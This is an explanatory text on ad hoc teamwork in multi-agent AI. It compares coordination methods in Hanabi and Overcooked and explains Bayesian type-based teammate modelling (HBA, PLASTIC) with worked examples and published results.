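Reading everything literally wastes information, so the training is repeated. The first policy, called level 1, can serve as π₀ for level 2, which interprets a hint as coming from someone who shares useful facts. Level 2 then serves as π₀ for level 3, and so on. This reintroduces conventions, but each one develops from the level below, so separate runs tend to develop the same ones.

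The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. Rank Bot signals playable cards mainly by rank, and Color Bot mainly by colour. Clone Bot imitates people, based on 240,954 games from an online platform.

| Training method | With itself | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAD (self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
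| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents score almost the same in self-play and cross-play, as the uniqueness theorem predicts, and they reach nearly 21 points without using conventions. By level 4, the agents match Other-Play's self-play score and still lose very little in cross-play.

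The loss is much larger with Clone Bot. Clone Bot averages 21.01 points with a copy of itself, so the best response to it must average at least that much. The loss formula from the previous section therefore gives a loss of at least 4.25 points for the level 4 agent and at least 12.46 for the Other-Play agent.

In three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents averaged 23.98 points with copies of themselves, 17.36 in teams drawn from three separate training runs, and 12.18 in teams with Clone Bot, which imitates human play. Level 4 agents trained with Off-Belief Learning averaged 23.38, 23.02 and 13.88. Off-Belief Learning thus raised the score across separate runs by more than 5 points, but the score with Clone Bot by less than 2.

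### Newer tests with human-like partners

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) provides a shared test of Hanabi agents with human-like partners. These partners began as models trained to imitate 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online community. Models trained only by imitation handled unfamiliar situations badly, so the three-player ones scored zero in at least 66% of games, even when playing with copies of themselves. Further training through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour, cut this to under 0.4%, but the resulting "human proxies" were up to 8 percentage points less accurate at predicting human moves than the imitation models.

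Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on a server so that developers can't train against them, and limit each entrant to 1,000 games. In the two-player game, the proxies averaged 22.76 points with each other. A level 4 Off-Belief Learning agent averaged 21.04 with them, an Other-Play agent 13.91 and a self-play agent 10.16. The Other-Play agent's median score was 19, well above its average, so it usually coordinated fairly well but sometimes failed completely.

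Off-Belief Learning uses no human data, yet it beat an agent that was trained to play well with an imitation model and averaged 19.41. The imitation model had learned from only the 1,858 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released. When they trained the same kind of agent using their full dataset, it averaged 22.59. Training with enough data about the likely partners therefore worked better than general-purpose training, at least when the test partners came from the same population. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested the proxies against real people.

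A later test shows how much these results depend on the choice of partner. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) paired Hanabi agents with the two-player proxies and with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program that follows a basic set of the same community's conventions. Level 4 Off-Belief Learning agents averaged 19.70 with the proxies but only 5.19 with the bot, which averages 21.05 with itself. The proxies may cope better with an unusual partner because they learned from many players with varied habits, whereas the bot follows strict rules.

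Another method in the same test uses self-play but rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied during training, which discourages arbitrary conventions. Its agents averaged 24.43 in cross-play, nearly the same as in self-play, but 11.64 with the proxies and 4.41 with the Will-Hanabi bot. All the training runs had found strategies that worked well with each other but poorly with the other partners.

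### OvercookedV2 and agents that write code

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that practice in more situations would not be enough. The cooks have different information, chance affects the game, and some kitchens require them to establish a convention during play. The table averages published scores over six kitchens. The self-play and Other-Play results come from Gessler and colleagues, and the last two rows from Chirra and colleagues.

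| Method | With itself | Cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Self-play with more varied situations | 164 | 12 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
| Programs written by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Scores can be negative because serving the wrong dish loses points. Other-Play recovered only a small part of the score lost with unfamiliar partners. Training with varied populations of partners may also help, though no single algorithm of this kind did best on every task in the *JaxAHT* comparison.

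The language models did far better. Chirra and colleagues gave each model the rules of the game and two hours to write a program that would cooperate with programs written independently. The model could not see those other programs, so it tested its program mainly with copies of that same program, though Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote some alternative partners. The finished program ran without further help from the model. In the two kitchens where partners must form a convention during play, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 172 and 218 in cross-play, while Other-Play agents averaged −3 and −11. Some programs check whether the partner is following an expected convention and change their own behaviour if it isn't.

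Pairs of programs by different models also beat the best earlier cross-play scores, so the programs' success can't be explained only by a model's tendency to produce similar strategies each time. The training data may also have included descriptions of the benchmark, although GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens and the models also did well in two new ones. Hayler and colleagues had found that older language models often failed at much simpler coordination games. Chirra and colleagues used newer models and let them revise their programs repeatedly, but weaker models still did worse in their tests.

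In Hanabi, the programs were less impressive when paired with copies of themselves but more flexible with other partners. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 20.55 with their own copies, 19.34 with the human proxies and 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot. When Chirra and colleagues gave the model a written description of the bot's conventions, its programs averaged 20.25 with the bot.

They also combined the two approaches by training a neural network through self-play while encouraging it to choose the same actions as a program that followed the written conventions. The best version averaged 24.14 in cross-play, 21.75 with the proxies and 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot. It kept almost all of self-play's skill and learned conventions that these partners shared.

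### One policy for every partner

Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning each produce a single policy before the agent meets its partner. The agent's network has a memory of the game so far, so the agent's actions can depend on what its partner has done. But neither method trains the agent to work out which convention the partner is using. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of Off-Belief Learning and point out that people often adapt to each other and establish new conventions within a single game.

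Their own results show how many points an agent can lose by using one fixed policy with every partner. Suppose that half of an agent's partners are Rank Bot and half are Color Bot. Other-Play would average 13.43 points, because it does well with Rank Bot and badly with Color Bot. Level 4 Off-Belief Learning does better with Color Bot than with Rank Bot, but the gap is smaller, and it would average 18.12. An agent that knew its partner and used the better policy each time would average 22.30. This comparison somewhat favors Other-Play, because Rank Bot is itself one of the Other-Play agents. The safe option in the door game also earns less than an agent could earn if it knew its partner.

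The written conventions gave Claude Fable 5.1's programs this kind of advantage with the Will-Hanabi bot, adding more than 5 points a game. But someone had to know in advance which conventions the bot used. An ad hoc agent usually has no such description and has to infer its partner's policy from how the partner plays.

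## How does an agent update its belief about a teammate and act on it?

An agent that does not know its teammate's policy can assign a probability to each candidate type, update the probabilities after every action it sees, and choose the action with the highest expected reward under the updated probabilities. Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA) is a general algorithm for doing this. If the teammate keeps the same type and that type is on the agent's list, the agent's predictions of what will happen next eventually become correct. Even then, the agent may not choose the best action, because it may never learn how its teammate would respond to actions the agent hasn't tried.

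### Types and the stochastic Bayesian game

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, introduced types to avoid an infinite regress. In his example, two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on without end.

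Harsanyi replaced these beliefs about beliefs with a single probability distribution that every player knows. Before play begins, chance draws a type for each player from this distribution, and each player sees only its own type. A firm's type determines both its costs and how much it knows about its rival, so its beliefs at every level can be calculated from its type and the shared distribution.

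An ad hoc agent can't take over this solution unchanged, because nobody has told it which types exist or how likely each one is. Even among game theorists, according to Albrecht and colleagues, the assumption that players know the true distribution was controversial at the time. Harsanyi's basic model also has no surroundings that change as the players act. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore combined it with the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953 and in which actions move the players from one state to another. Their stochastic Bayesian game consists of:

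- a set of states, such as the possible positions of players and food in level-based foraging, with a starting state and some final states that end the game;
- a set of players, each with a set of actions and a payoff for every combination of state and actions;
- a set of possible types for each player, each of which determines a complete policy;
- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state after the players act;
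- a type distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of types.

At each step, the players' types are drawn at random, all players act at once and collect their payoffs, and the game moves to a new state. In the simplest case, the type distribution gives one combination of types probability 1, so every player keeps the same type throughout.

HBA controls one player. It has access to the rules, including T and its own payoffs, and observes every state and action. It does not have access to the other players' types or the type distribution. Instead, it uses a list of hypothesised types, which the designer must supply, and a belief over that list, which it calculates during play.

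### Updating the belief

Before play, the agent gives each type θ a prior probability P(θ). Let Hᵗ be the history up to time t, meaning all the states and actions so far, and let bᵗ be the teammate's action at time t. The agent's belief is then

Pr(θ | Hᵗ) ∝ P(θ) × π(b⁰ | H⁰, θ) × π(b¹ | H¹, θ) × … × π(bᵗ⁻¹ | Hᵗ⁻¹, θ),

where π(b | H, θ) is the probability that a teammate of type θ takes action b after history H. Albrecht and colleagues call this formula the product posterior. It is the standard form, and most earlier work on types used it too. The agent doesn't have to redo the whole product at every step, since it can treat its latest belief as the new prior and multiply in one more factor.

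Multiplication makes the update fast, but it also means that if the teammate takes an action to which a type gives probability zero, that type's probability drops to zero and stays there, however well the type predicted everything else. This is correct if the teammate has one fixed type, but it causes trouble if the teammate switches between types or if the type was only approximately right.

With several teammates, HBA keeps a separate belief about each one's type and multiplies these beliefs to get the probability of a combination of types. For three teammates with four possible types each, it stores 12 probabilities instead of 64. This assumes that the teammates' types are drawn independently. Teammates can still react to each other, because every type can respond to the full history, including what the other players did.

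In the door game from earlier, matching the teammate's door earns 1, the safe option earns 0.6, and the teammate picks L with probability 0.9 if it is type A and 0.2 if it is type B. Suppose the game lasts several rounds, and the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 in each type and sees its teammate's door after each round.

The update is easiest to follow using odds, the probability of type A divided by the probability of type B. The odds start at 1. Each L multiplies them by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each R divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8. After one L the odds are 4.5 to 1, so the belief in type A is 4.5/5.5 = 0.818. An R moves the odds further than an L because type A picks R only one time in ten, while type B picks L one time in five.

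If p is the belief in type A, then L is worth 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) in the next round and R is worth 0.1p + 0.8(1 − p). The best choice follows from these two values and the 0.6 on offer for the safe option:

| Teammate's doors so far | Belief in type A | Value of L | Value of R | Agent's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.500 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Safe option |
| L | 0.818 | 0.77 | 0.23 | L |
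| R | 0.111 | 0.28 | 0.72 | R |
| L, L | 0.953 | 0.87 | 0.13 | L |
| L, R (in either order) | 0.360 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Safe option |
| L, L, R | 0.717 | 0.70 | 0.30 | L |

The agent starts with the safe option and switches to a door after seeing one of its teammate's actions. If the teammate's first two actions differ, the agent returns to the safe option. After L, L, R it still picks L, but its expected gain is much smaller than it was before the R.

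Suppose the teammate is type A. The agent earns 0.6 in the first round. With probability 0.9 it has seen an L, so it picks L in the second round and expects 0.9. With probability 0.1 it has seen an R, so it picks R and expects 0.1. Its expected reward is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 in the second round and 1.42 over both rounds. Over the same two rounds, an agent that knew the type would average 1.8, one that always took the safe option would get 1.2, and one that was certain of type B would average 0.2. The expected reward per round then rises to about 0.84 in the third round and 0.88 in the fourth, against a maximum of 0.9.

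With a type B teammate, the same agent averages 1.28 over the first two rounds, while an agent that knew the type would average 1.6. Whichever type it meets, the agent does worse than one that knows the type, but it avoids the near-total failure of an agent with a fixed wrong assumption.

### Calculating what an action is worth

In the door game, the agent can consider one round at a time, because its choice has no effect on later rounds. In most games it does have an effect. A forager who walks towards an item changes both its own position and, perhaps, where its teammate goes next. To take this into account, HBA calculates the value of each action a with two equations that refer to each other. For a single teammate, they are

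E(a | H) = Σθ Pr(θ | H) Σb π(b | H, θ) Q(a, b | H)

Q(a, b | H) = Σs′ T(s′ | s, a, b) [u(s, a, b) + γ maxa′ E(a′ | H′)].

The first equation averages over the teammate's possible types and actions. For every type θ on the list and every action b, it multiplies the agent's current belief in that type, Pr(θ | H), by the probability that this type would choose b now and by Q(a, b | H), the value of the agent doing a while the teammate does b. It then adds up the products.

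The second equation calculates Q. The players' actions earn an immediate payoff u and lead from the current state s to a new state s′ with probability T. The agent then chooses its best action a′ again, and H′ is the history with the new actions and state added. The value of a′ comes from the first equation, which uses the second one again, and so on until the game ends or the agent stops looking ahead. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later payoffs count.

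The algorithm is named after its two sources. Averaging over types comes from Harsanyi's Bayesian games. The idea that an action is worth its immediate payoff plus the value of the best continuation comes from the mathematician Richard Bellman. Most planning and reinforcement learning is based on this idea.

Since each type is a complete policy, the agent can apply these equations in situations it has never seen. An agent that learns only by counting its teammate's actions needs separate evidence for each situation. Once an agent using HBA has inferred that a forager always heads for the nearest item, it can predict that forager's moves anywhere on the grid.

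### Using an uncertain belief

A simpler method is to pick the likeliest type and play the best response to it. When the belief is close to certain, this gives nearly the same result with much less computation. When the belief is less certain, the method can choose a worse action, because the best action may not be the best response to any single type. In the door game, the best response to A is L and the best response to B is R, so an agent that always responds to the likeliest type never takes the safe option. After seeing one L and one R, it believes in type B with probability 0.64 and picks R, which is worth 0.55, while the safe option is worth 0.6. In the first round, the types are equally likely, so it has to guess and averages 0.5.

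HBA weights all the types, so it finds the safe option. But it matters whether the agent also considers that its belief will change. If the safe option instead ended the round before the teammate picked a door, an agent that took it would still get 0.6 but would learn nothing about its teammate.

An agent that weights the types by its current belief, and plans as if that belief will stay the same, values L at 0.55 and the safe option at 0.6. It takes the safe option and learns nothing about its teammate, so its belief stays the same and it makes the same choice every round. With a type A teammate, it gives up 0.3 a round for as long as the game lasts.

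An agent that plans for what it will learn considers both rounds together. If it picks L in the first round, it expects only 0.55, but it then sees which door its teammate chose. With probability 0.55 it sees L and can choose an option worth 0.773 in the second round. With probability 0.45 it sees R and can choose one worth 0.722. The second round is therefore worth 0.75 on average, for a total of 1.30, compared with 1.20 for taking the safe option twice. So the agent tries a door first, giving up 0.05 in the first round relative to the safe option because it expects to gain 0.15 in the second from what it learns.

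This agent explores without being told to, because picking L has the highest expected reward over two rounds. If only one round were left, it would take the safe option, because it could not use the information later. If the safe option paid 0.75, the agent would not explore even with two rounds left, because picking L first would have an expected total reward of 1.31, compared with 1.50 for taking the safe option in both rounds.

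The equations above produce this behaviour because they use the belief Pr(θ | H), where H includes the imagined actions, so the agent also imagines how its belief would change after each action its teammate might take. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's original definition of HBA used the belief at the real current history throughout the calculation, which corresponds to the agent that never leaves the safe option. Albrecht and colleagues let the belief change with the imagined history, and point out that this makes separate exploration rules unnecessary in principle.

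Chalkiadakis and Boutilier proposed a related Bayesian method in 2003 for agents that learn alongside others. The agents weigh the drawbacks of exploring against the "value of information", which is how much they expect the information to improve their later decisions. Albrecht and colleagues say deliberate exploration may still be useful in practice if the agent can look only a few steps ahead or learns new types during play. An agent also can't correctly estimate what exploring will reveal if its list of types doesn't include its teammate's real type.

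### The cost of looking ahead

Computation grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. In the original door game, the agent has three actions and its teammate has two, which gives six combinations per round. Looking ten rounds ahead means considering 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) sequences. In level-based foraging with three players and five actions each, there are 125 combinations per step, so looking 30 steps ahead would mean considering about 10⁶³ sequences.

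Nobody can evaluate that many sequences, so Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used sampling in their foraging experiments. After every real step in the largest experiment, HBA simulated ten possible futures of up to 30 steps, drawing the other players' actions according to its belief and its types, and then updated its stored estimates of each action's value. Sampling makes large games manageable, but the agent can miss rare events, and its estimates are no longer exact.

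*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) keeps the belief update but uses a large language model for planning, in Overcooked and a similar kitchen game called Burrito. The agent considers a list of skills, or multi-step tasks, that its partner might be carrying out. For each skill, it multiplies the probabilities of the partner's recent movements, as in the product posterior. It has no access to the partner's program, so it estimates these probabilities from how it would move if it were carrying out that skill. The language model receives the most likely skill and the full set of probabilities, then chooses a skill for the agent.

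In this design, a good belief is of little use if the agent doesn't act on it. An agent on its way to collect an onion may realise that its partner is doing the same, but it will still finish the trip unless something interrupts it. Goel and colleagues define the "belief-action gap" as the share of decisions in which the agent has correctly identified its partner's skill but starts or continues a skill that doesn't complement it. HBA avoids the delay in the onion example because it recalculates the value of every action at each step.

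Their solution is to interrupt the agent's current skill when its partner does something very unlikely given the skill the agent thought the partner was using. The agent checks for this before updating its belief, because the updated belief might favor a skill that explains the surprising action, which would hide the contradiction. The agent interrupts its skill only if its earlier estimate was stable and fairly confident, so that one odd movement does not make it abandon its plan.

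In two kitchen layouts, this method reduced the belief-action gap. It did not clearly raise the team's reward, since simpler rules for when to replan could reach similar scores. But those rules called the planner more than 100 times a game, roughly a hundred times as often as this method did.

### When do the predictions become correct?

The main guarantee for this kind of updating comes from economics. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeat the same game forever and update their beliefs about each other's strategies by Bayes' rule. They proved that the players' predictions of future play become accurate in the long run if, roughly, their initial beliefs give positive probability to everything that can happen under the strategies actually in use.

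Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2014), in *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types*, extended the result to stochastic Bayesian games. Their proof treats chance as an additional player whose "actions" are the moves from one state to the next, which turns a game with many states into one with a single state. The theorem says that for any margin of error ε, however small, there is a time after which

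(1 − ε) × P(future | belief) ≤ P(future | true type) ≤ (1 + ε) × P(future | belief)

for every future that can really occur. It has three conditions: the teammate keeps the same type throughout, that type is on the agent's list, and the agent gives every type on the list a positive prior probability. The agent also has to use the product posterior and see all states and actions.

These conditions are enough to keep the agent from being wrong forever. Before the game, the probability that the agent gives to any sequence of actions is the average of the probabilities given by its types, weighted by their priors. It is therefore at least the prior of the true type times the probability that the true type gives to the sequence. With ten equally likely types, the agent's probability for what actually happens is always at least a tenth of the true type's, even after a million steps. If the agent's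 predictions stayed noticeably wrong, the errors would multiply and push the ratio of its probability to the true type's towards zero, which this lower bound rules out. There is no such bound if the true type has a prior of zero or isn't on the list.

The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, but *The speed of rational learning* (1999) shows that, under Kalai and Lehrer's condition, the error in predictions of the near future generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, except in a share of periods that approaches zero. Learning can be much faster when the agent considers only a few clearly different types. In the door game with a type A teammate, the odds in favour of A grow by a typical factor of about 3.1 per round, so they usually reach ten to one within a few rounds.

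Albrecht and colleagues saw similar speeds in 78 simple two-player games with two actions per player. When the list contained ten types, including the true one, HBA often identified it after three to five rounds, and in most cases in under 20. But the choice of prior could affect rewards long afterwards, because the agent's first few actions influenced how the other player behaved.

Similar types take longer to tell apart. If type A picked L with probability 0.55 and type B with probability 0.45, the odds in favor of the correct type would grow by only about 2% a round, and reaching ten to one would typically take more than 100 rounds. The agent would lose nothing by not knowing its teammate's type, however, because the safe option is best with both.

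An agent can also predict its teammate correctly without ever identifying the teammate's type. Albrecht and colleagues give an example with two actions, C and D. The teammate plays C as long as the agent played C in the previous round. After the agent plays D, the teammate switches permanently to D with probability 0.1 if it is the first type and 0.5 if it is the second. If the agent always plays C, both types always play C too, so the agent's predictions are always right but it never learns which type it has met. If the agent plays D and the teammate then switches, the agent's belief in the second type rises from an equal prior of 50% to 0.5/0.6, or 83%. It then stays at 83%, because both types play D in every later round.

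This matters for rewards because the theorem covers only what will happen given how the agent actually behaves. To choose well, the agent also needs to know what would happen if it acted differently. In the revised door game, the agent that always takes the safe option correctly predicts that each round will end before its teammate moves, but it loses 0.3 a round with a type A teammate.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy originally argued that an agent using HBA would become optimally efficient with any teammate that has a fixed policy, if that policy was on the agent's list. Their argument assumed that the agent would eventually know the teammate's type, and the revised door game is a counterexample for their original version of the algorithm. An agent that updates its belief while it plans can also remain uncertain, but if it looks far enough ahead, it does so only when finding out would lose more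 reward than the information would gain.

Kalai and Lehrer also proved that if every player learns and plans in this way, with compatible beliefs, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. This result is less useful for ad hoc teamwork because the agent's teammates may not be Bayesian learners and because, as the matching games showed, some equilibria are much worse for a team than others.

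### HBA in level-based foraging

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tested HBA in games where several of the theorem's conditions did not hold. HBA controlled one of three players collecting eight food items on a 10×10 grid. Each of the other two players could have any of six types of policy. Four types were simple rules, such as heading for the closest visible item or the closest one the player could lift alone. The other two types were learning algorithms. Each player not controlled by HBA also had a 20% chance of being "defective", meaning it changed its type at random every 10 to 30 steps.

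HBA's list contained only the four simple rules, and even those were slightly wrong because they assumed that a player could see the whole grid. The real players could see only five, seven or nine squares away.

Three learning algorithms served as baselines. JAL counts how often each player takes each action in each state and uses those counts to plan. CJAL does the same but keeps separate counts for each of its own actions. WoLF-PHC gradually shifts its policy towards actions that have worked well. All the algorithms could use a simulator of the game to plan ahead, and all played the same 1,000 games.

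HBA with the product posterior was more than twice as efficient as the alternatives, and HBA with a variant that gives recent actions more weight was more than three times as efficient. Efficiency means the average payoff per step in games that the team completed within 1,000 steps. HBA also completed about 83% of games, compared with 73% for JAL, 75% for CJAL and 74% for WoLF-PHC.

Some of this advantage came from HBA's list of types, which gave it four reasonable guesses about how foragers behave, while JAL and CJAL had to learn everything from the teammates' actions in a game with a huge number of states. The experiment therefore shows that a few approximate types can be much better than none, but it can't separate the value of Bayesian updating from that of the designer's knowledge. The simple rules also fit some teammates they weren't written for. When a teammate was using JAL or CJAL,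 HBA often classified it as heading for the closest item, which was roughly what those algorithms had learned to do.

A version of HBA that always knew its teammates' types was even more efficient, so the ordinary version lost some reward because it was uncertain about its teammates. Six people each played all 1,000 games over seven days. They completed every game, and the best of them was more efficient than even the version that knew the types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this partly to people's ability to plan further ahead.

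### HBA at a science exhibition

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also tested HBA with 427 visitors to the Royal Society's Summer Science Exhibition in London in 2012. The visitors were 9 to 72 years old, with an average age of about 17. Each chose one of two games and played it for 20 rounds against HBA and 20 rounds against a learning algorithm, in random order and without knowing which was which.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which 186 people chose, each player cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In any single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does. But many people respond to the previous round, and an agent that predicts this has a reason to cooperate. Against someone who cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move, ten rounds of cooperation earn 30 points,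 while ten rounds of defection earn 14, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine.

HBA had a list of five types, including a player who always cooperates and one who copies the previous move, and it planned up to ten rounds ahead. In more than 28% of its games, both players cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds. CJAL, the other algorithm, did not achieve this in any game. The two players' combined points were significantly higher with HBA, although HBA's own average score was about the same as CJAL's.

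The other 241 visitors played rock-paper-scissors, where the best defence is to choose at random. People find this difficult and tend to fall into patterns, such as copying the opponent's last move or avoiding their own recent moves. HBA's list included several of these patterns. HBA won 53.71% of the time, compared with 43.98% for JAL. This difference was significant, but again their average scores did not differ significantly. HBA looked only one round ahead, so planning ahead played no role. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy credit its higher winning rate to how quickly it detected changes in a player's pattern, using the posterior that favours recent actions.

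Neither game gives the players a shared reward, so they test only part of what ad hoc teamwork requires. But they show that a few hand-written types can be accurate enough to predict strangers within 20 rounds, even when the strangers are people, whose behaviour no short list of types describes exactly.

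## Where do the hypotheses come from, and do they fit teammates the agent has never met?

An expert can write an agent's types by hand, a program can generate them, or the agent can learn them from data about past teammates. None of these methods guarantees that a new teammate will match any of the types. But in the pursuit game, types based on some programmers' agents were accurate enough to help with agents that other people had written. PLASTIC, the algorithm behind that result, learns from past teammates and then works out during play which of them a new teammate most resembles.

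### Written, generated and learned types

Hand-written types need no data, and a few simple ones can work well, as HBA's four foraging rules did. But they include only the behaviors the expert thought of. Barrett and colleagues warn that their four predator policies may be biased because the person who designed them was thinking about ad hoc teamwork. They wrote no types for robot soccer because they could not say what a representative set would look like.

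Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, generated types automatically for simple two-player games. One of their methods starts from a target sequence of joint actions. A "leader" type plays its part and punishes the other player for departing from the sequence, a "follower" type doesn't punish, and a "trigger" type plays defensively for the rest of the game after a single departure. Two other methods evolve either decision trees or small neural networks over many generations. Selection favoured types that scored well and differed from the others, because the trees otherwise became nearly identical.

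In larger games, researchers usually generate teammates by reinforcement learning. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* ran self-play ten times for each layout and saved five versions of the policy from each run, which gave 50 candidate teammates. Their skill ranges from poor in the early versions to good in the late ones. The collection may not cover a range of conventions, though, because separate runs sometimes learn nearly the same one, as the Rainbow agents did in Hanabi.

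Newer methods, which *JaxAHT* includes, are designed to produce varied teammates. BRDiv trains a set of teammates together with a best response to each. CoMeDi trains teammates one after another to have different conventions, while discouraging them from sabotaging unfamiliar partners just to look different. ROTATE alternates between training the agent and generating new teammates that exploit its current weaknesses. Most researchers use these collections to train a single adaptive agent, but each generated policy could also serve as a type.

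### Two versions of PLASTIC

PLASTIC stands for "Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation". Before play, the agent learns about each of its past teammates and adds any types that an expert has supplied. During play, it chooses actions using its current belief about which of these the new teammate resembles, and updates that belief after each observation. PLASTIC has two versions, which store different kinds of knowledge.

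PLASTIC-Model stores a separate model for each past teammate, which predicts that teammate's actions. In the pursuit task, Barrett and colleagues used decision trees, whose inputs included the other players' relative positions, which cells beside the prey were occupied, and the teammate's last two moves. The agent plans by simulating many futures. In each simulation, it draws one model at random according to its belief and uses that model until the end. If it drew a new model at every step, the simulation could reach situations that no single model would lead to.

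PLASTIC-Policy instead stores a complete policy for playing with each past team. *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015) introduced it for robot soccer, where positions and speeds vary continuously and planning during play is difficult. A planner can also choose actions that appear to work only because its model of the game is wrong. The agent avoids this by learning each policy from the actual results of practice with that team.

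The agent also uses its records of these practice games to recognise teams. When the players and ball move from one arrangement to another, it searches its records of each past team for the most similar starting arrangement and looks at what that team did next. The closer this is to what has just happened, the higher the probability it gives to that team having made the move. It then follows the policy for the most likely team.

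PLASTIC-Policy can handle more complicated games than PLASTIC-Model, but it needs a policy for every combination of teammates. With seven kinds of teammate and three places on the team, it would need 84 policies, while PLASTIC-Model would need only seven models. PLASTIC-Policy also uses only the policy for the most likely team, so it can miss an action that is good on average but not the best response to any one team, such as the safe option in the door game.

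### A softer version of Bayes' rule

Both versions of PLASTIC start by giving every model the same probability. After each observation, they use a rule called the polynomial weights algorithm. A model m that gave probability P(a | m) to the teammate's action a has a loss of 1 − P(a | m), so better predictions have smaller losses. The agent then reduces each model's probability in proportion to its loss:

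P(m | a) ∝ P(m) × [1 − η(1 − P(a | m))].

The designer sets η, which can be at most 0.5. If η were 1, the expression in square brackets would equal P(a | m) and the rule would be Bayes' rule. With a smaller η, each observation changes the belief less. Because η is at most 0.5, a model that gave zero probability to an observed action keeps at least half its weight before the agent rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

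Barrett and colleagues soften the update because they expect every model on the list to be slightly wrong. Suppose a teammate chooses among five possible moves on each of ten turns. Model 1 correctly predicts nine of the choices with certainty but gives the tenth zero probability. Model 2 always treats all five moves as equally likely. Bayes' rule eliminates model 1 and gives model 2 a probability of 100%, even though model 2 contains no information about the teammate. With η = 0.5, PLASTIC gives model 1 a probability of about 99%. With η = 0.1, the value used for soccer, it gives model 1 about 67%.

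The drawback is that the agent learns more slowly when one of the models is exactly right. In the door game with a type A teammate, the odds in favour of A typically reach ten to one after about two rounds under Bayes' rule, about six with η = 0.5 and about 39 with η = 0.1. Barrett and colleagues say informal tests supported their choice, but they give no scores for an otherwise identical agent using Bayes' rule.

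They also say that the rule is guaranteed to converge to the true model if that model is on the list. This is right for a teammate whose actions are fully predictable, because the true model then never has a loss, but it can be wrong for a teammate that acts partly at random. Suppose a teammate picks L 70% of the time and R otherwise, and the agent compares the true model with one that always predicts L. The true model's average loss is 0.42, and the false model's is 0.30. After 70 Ls and 30 Rs, with η = 0.1, the false model is about three times as probable as the true one. Bayes' rule would have eliminated the false model after the first R.

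This error is harmless if the agent must choose between L and R, because L is the best response under both models. But if a safe option gave a reward of 0.8, the agent would still choose L and get only 0.7.

### Pursuit with predators written by students

Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC-Model by counting how many times the four predators caught the prey in 500 steps. After each capture, the prey moved to a random cell. In the baseline, the ad hoc agent copied its teammates' behaviour, so the team played as its programmer had intended.

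The first experiments used hand-written teammates whose exact policy the agent knew. On a 20×20 grid, the planning agent's team made 15.07 captures with one kind of randomly varying teammate, compared with 6.12 when the agent copied them. With another kind, it made 14.47 captures instead of 2.60. Planning a response worked much better than copying because the teammates' own policies were far from ideal. The agent did only slightly worse when it had to work out which of the four hand-written policies its teammates were using.

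The next teammates were 29 predators written for a class by students who had been asked to catch the prey as fast as possible and had heard nothing about ad hoc teamwork. When the agent used only the four hand-written types, its team made 13.36 captures, compared with 9.97 when it copied the students' program. An agent that knew the students' policies did better still.

The agent did surprisingly well, given that its predictions were barely better than chance by the score K. One likely reason is that the types got the most important things right, such as predators moving towards the prey. But much of the gain may have come from planning ahead, which the students' programs may have done badly. Barrett and colleagues didn't test an agent that planned with just one of the four types, so we can't tell from the experiment how much it helped to have several to choose from.

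They then replaced the hand-written types with decision trees, each trained on 50,000 steps of one student's team. This raised K considerably:

| Teammates | The agent's types | Grid | K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written | The same hand-written policies | 5×5 | 0.719 |
| Hand-written | The same hand-written policies | 20×20 | 0.360 |
| 29 student predators | Hand-written policies | 20×20 | 0.098 |
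| 29 student predators | Models of the other 28 | 20×20 | 0.280 |
| 29 student predators | Models of all 29 | 20×20 | 0.301 |

The rise from 0.098 to 0.280 suggests that other students' programs are a much better guide to an unknown student's program than an expert's four guesses. The small difference between 0.280 and 0.301 is harder to interpret because these scores seem to measure the agent's predictions before it has narrowed down its list of models. At that stage, adding one correct model to 28 others can't change the average prediction much.

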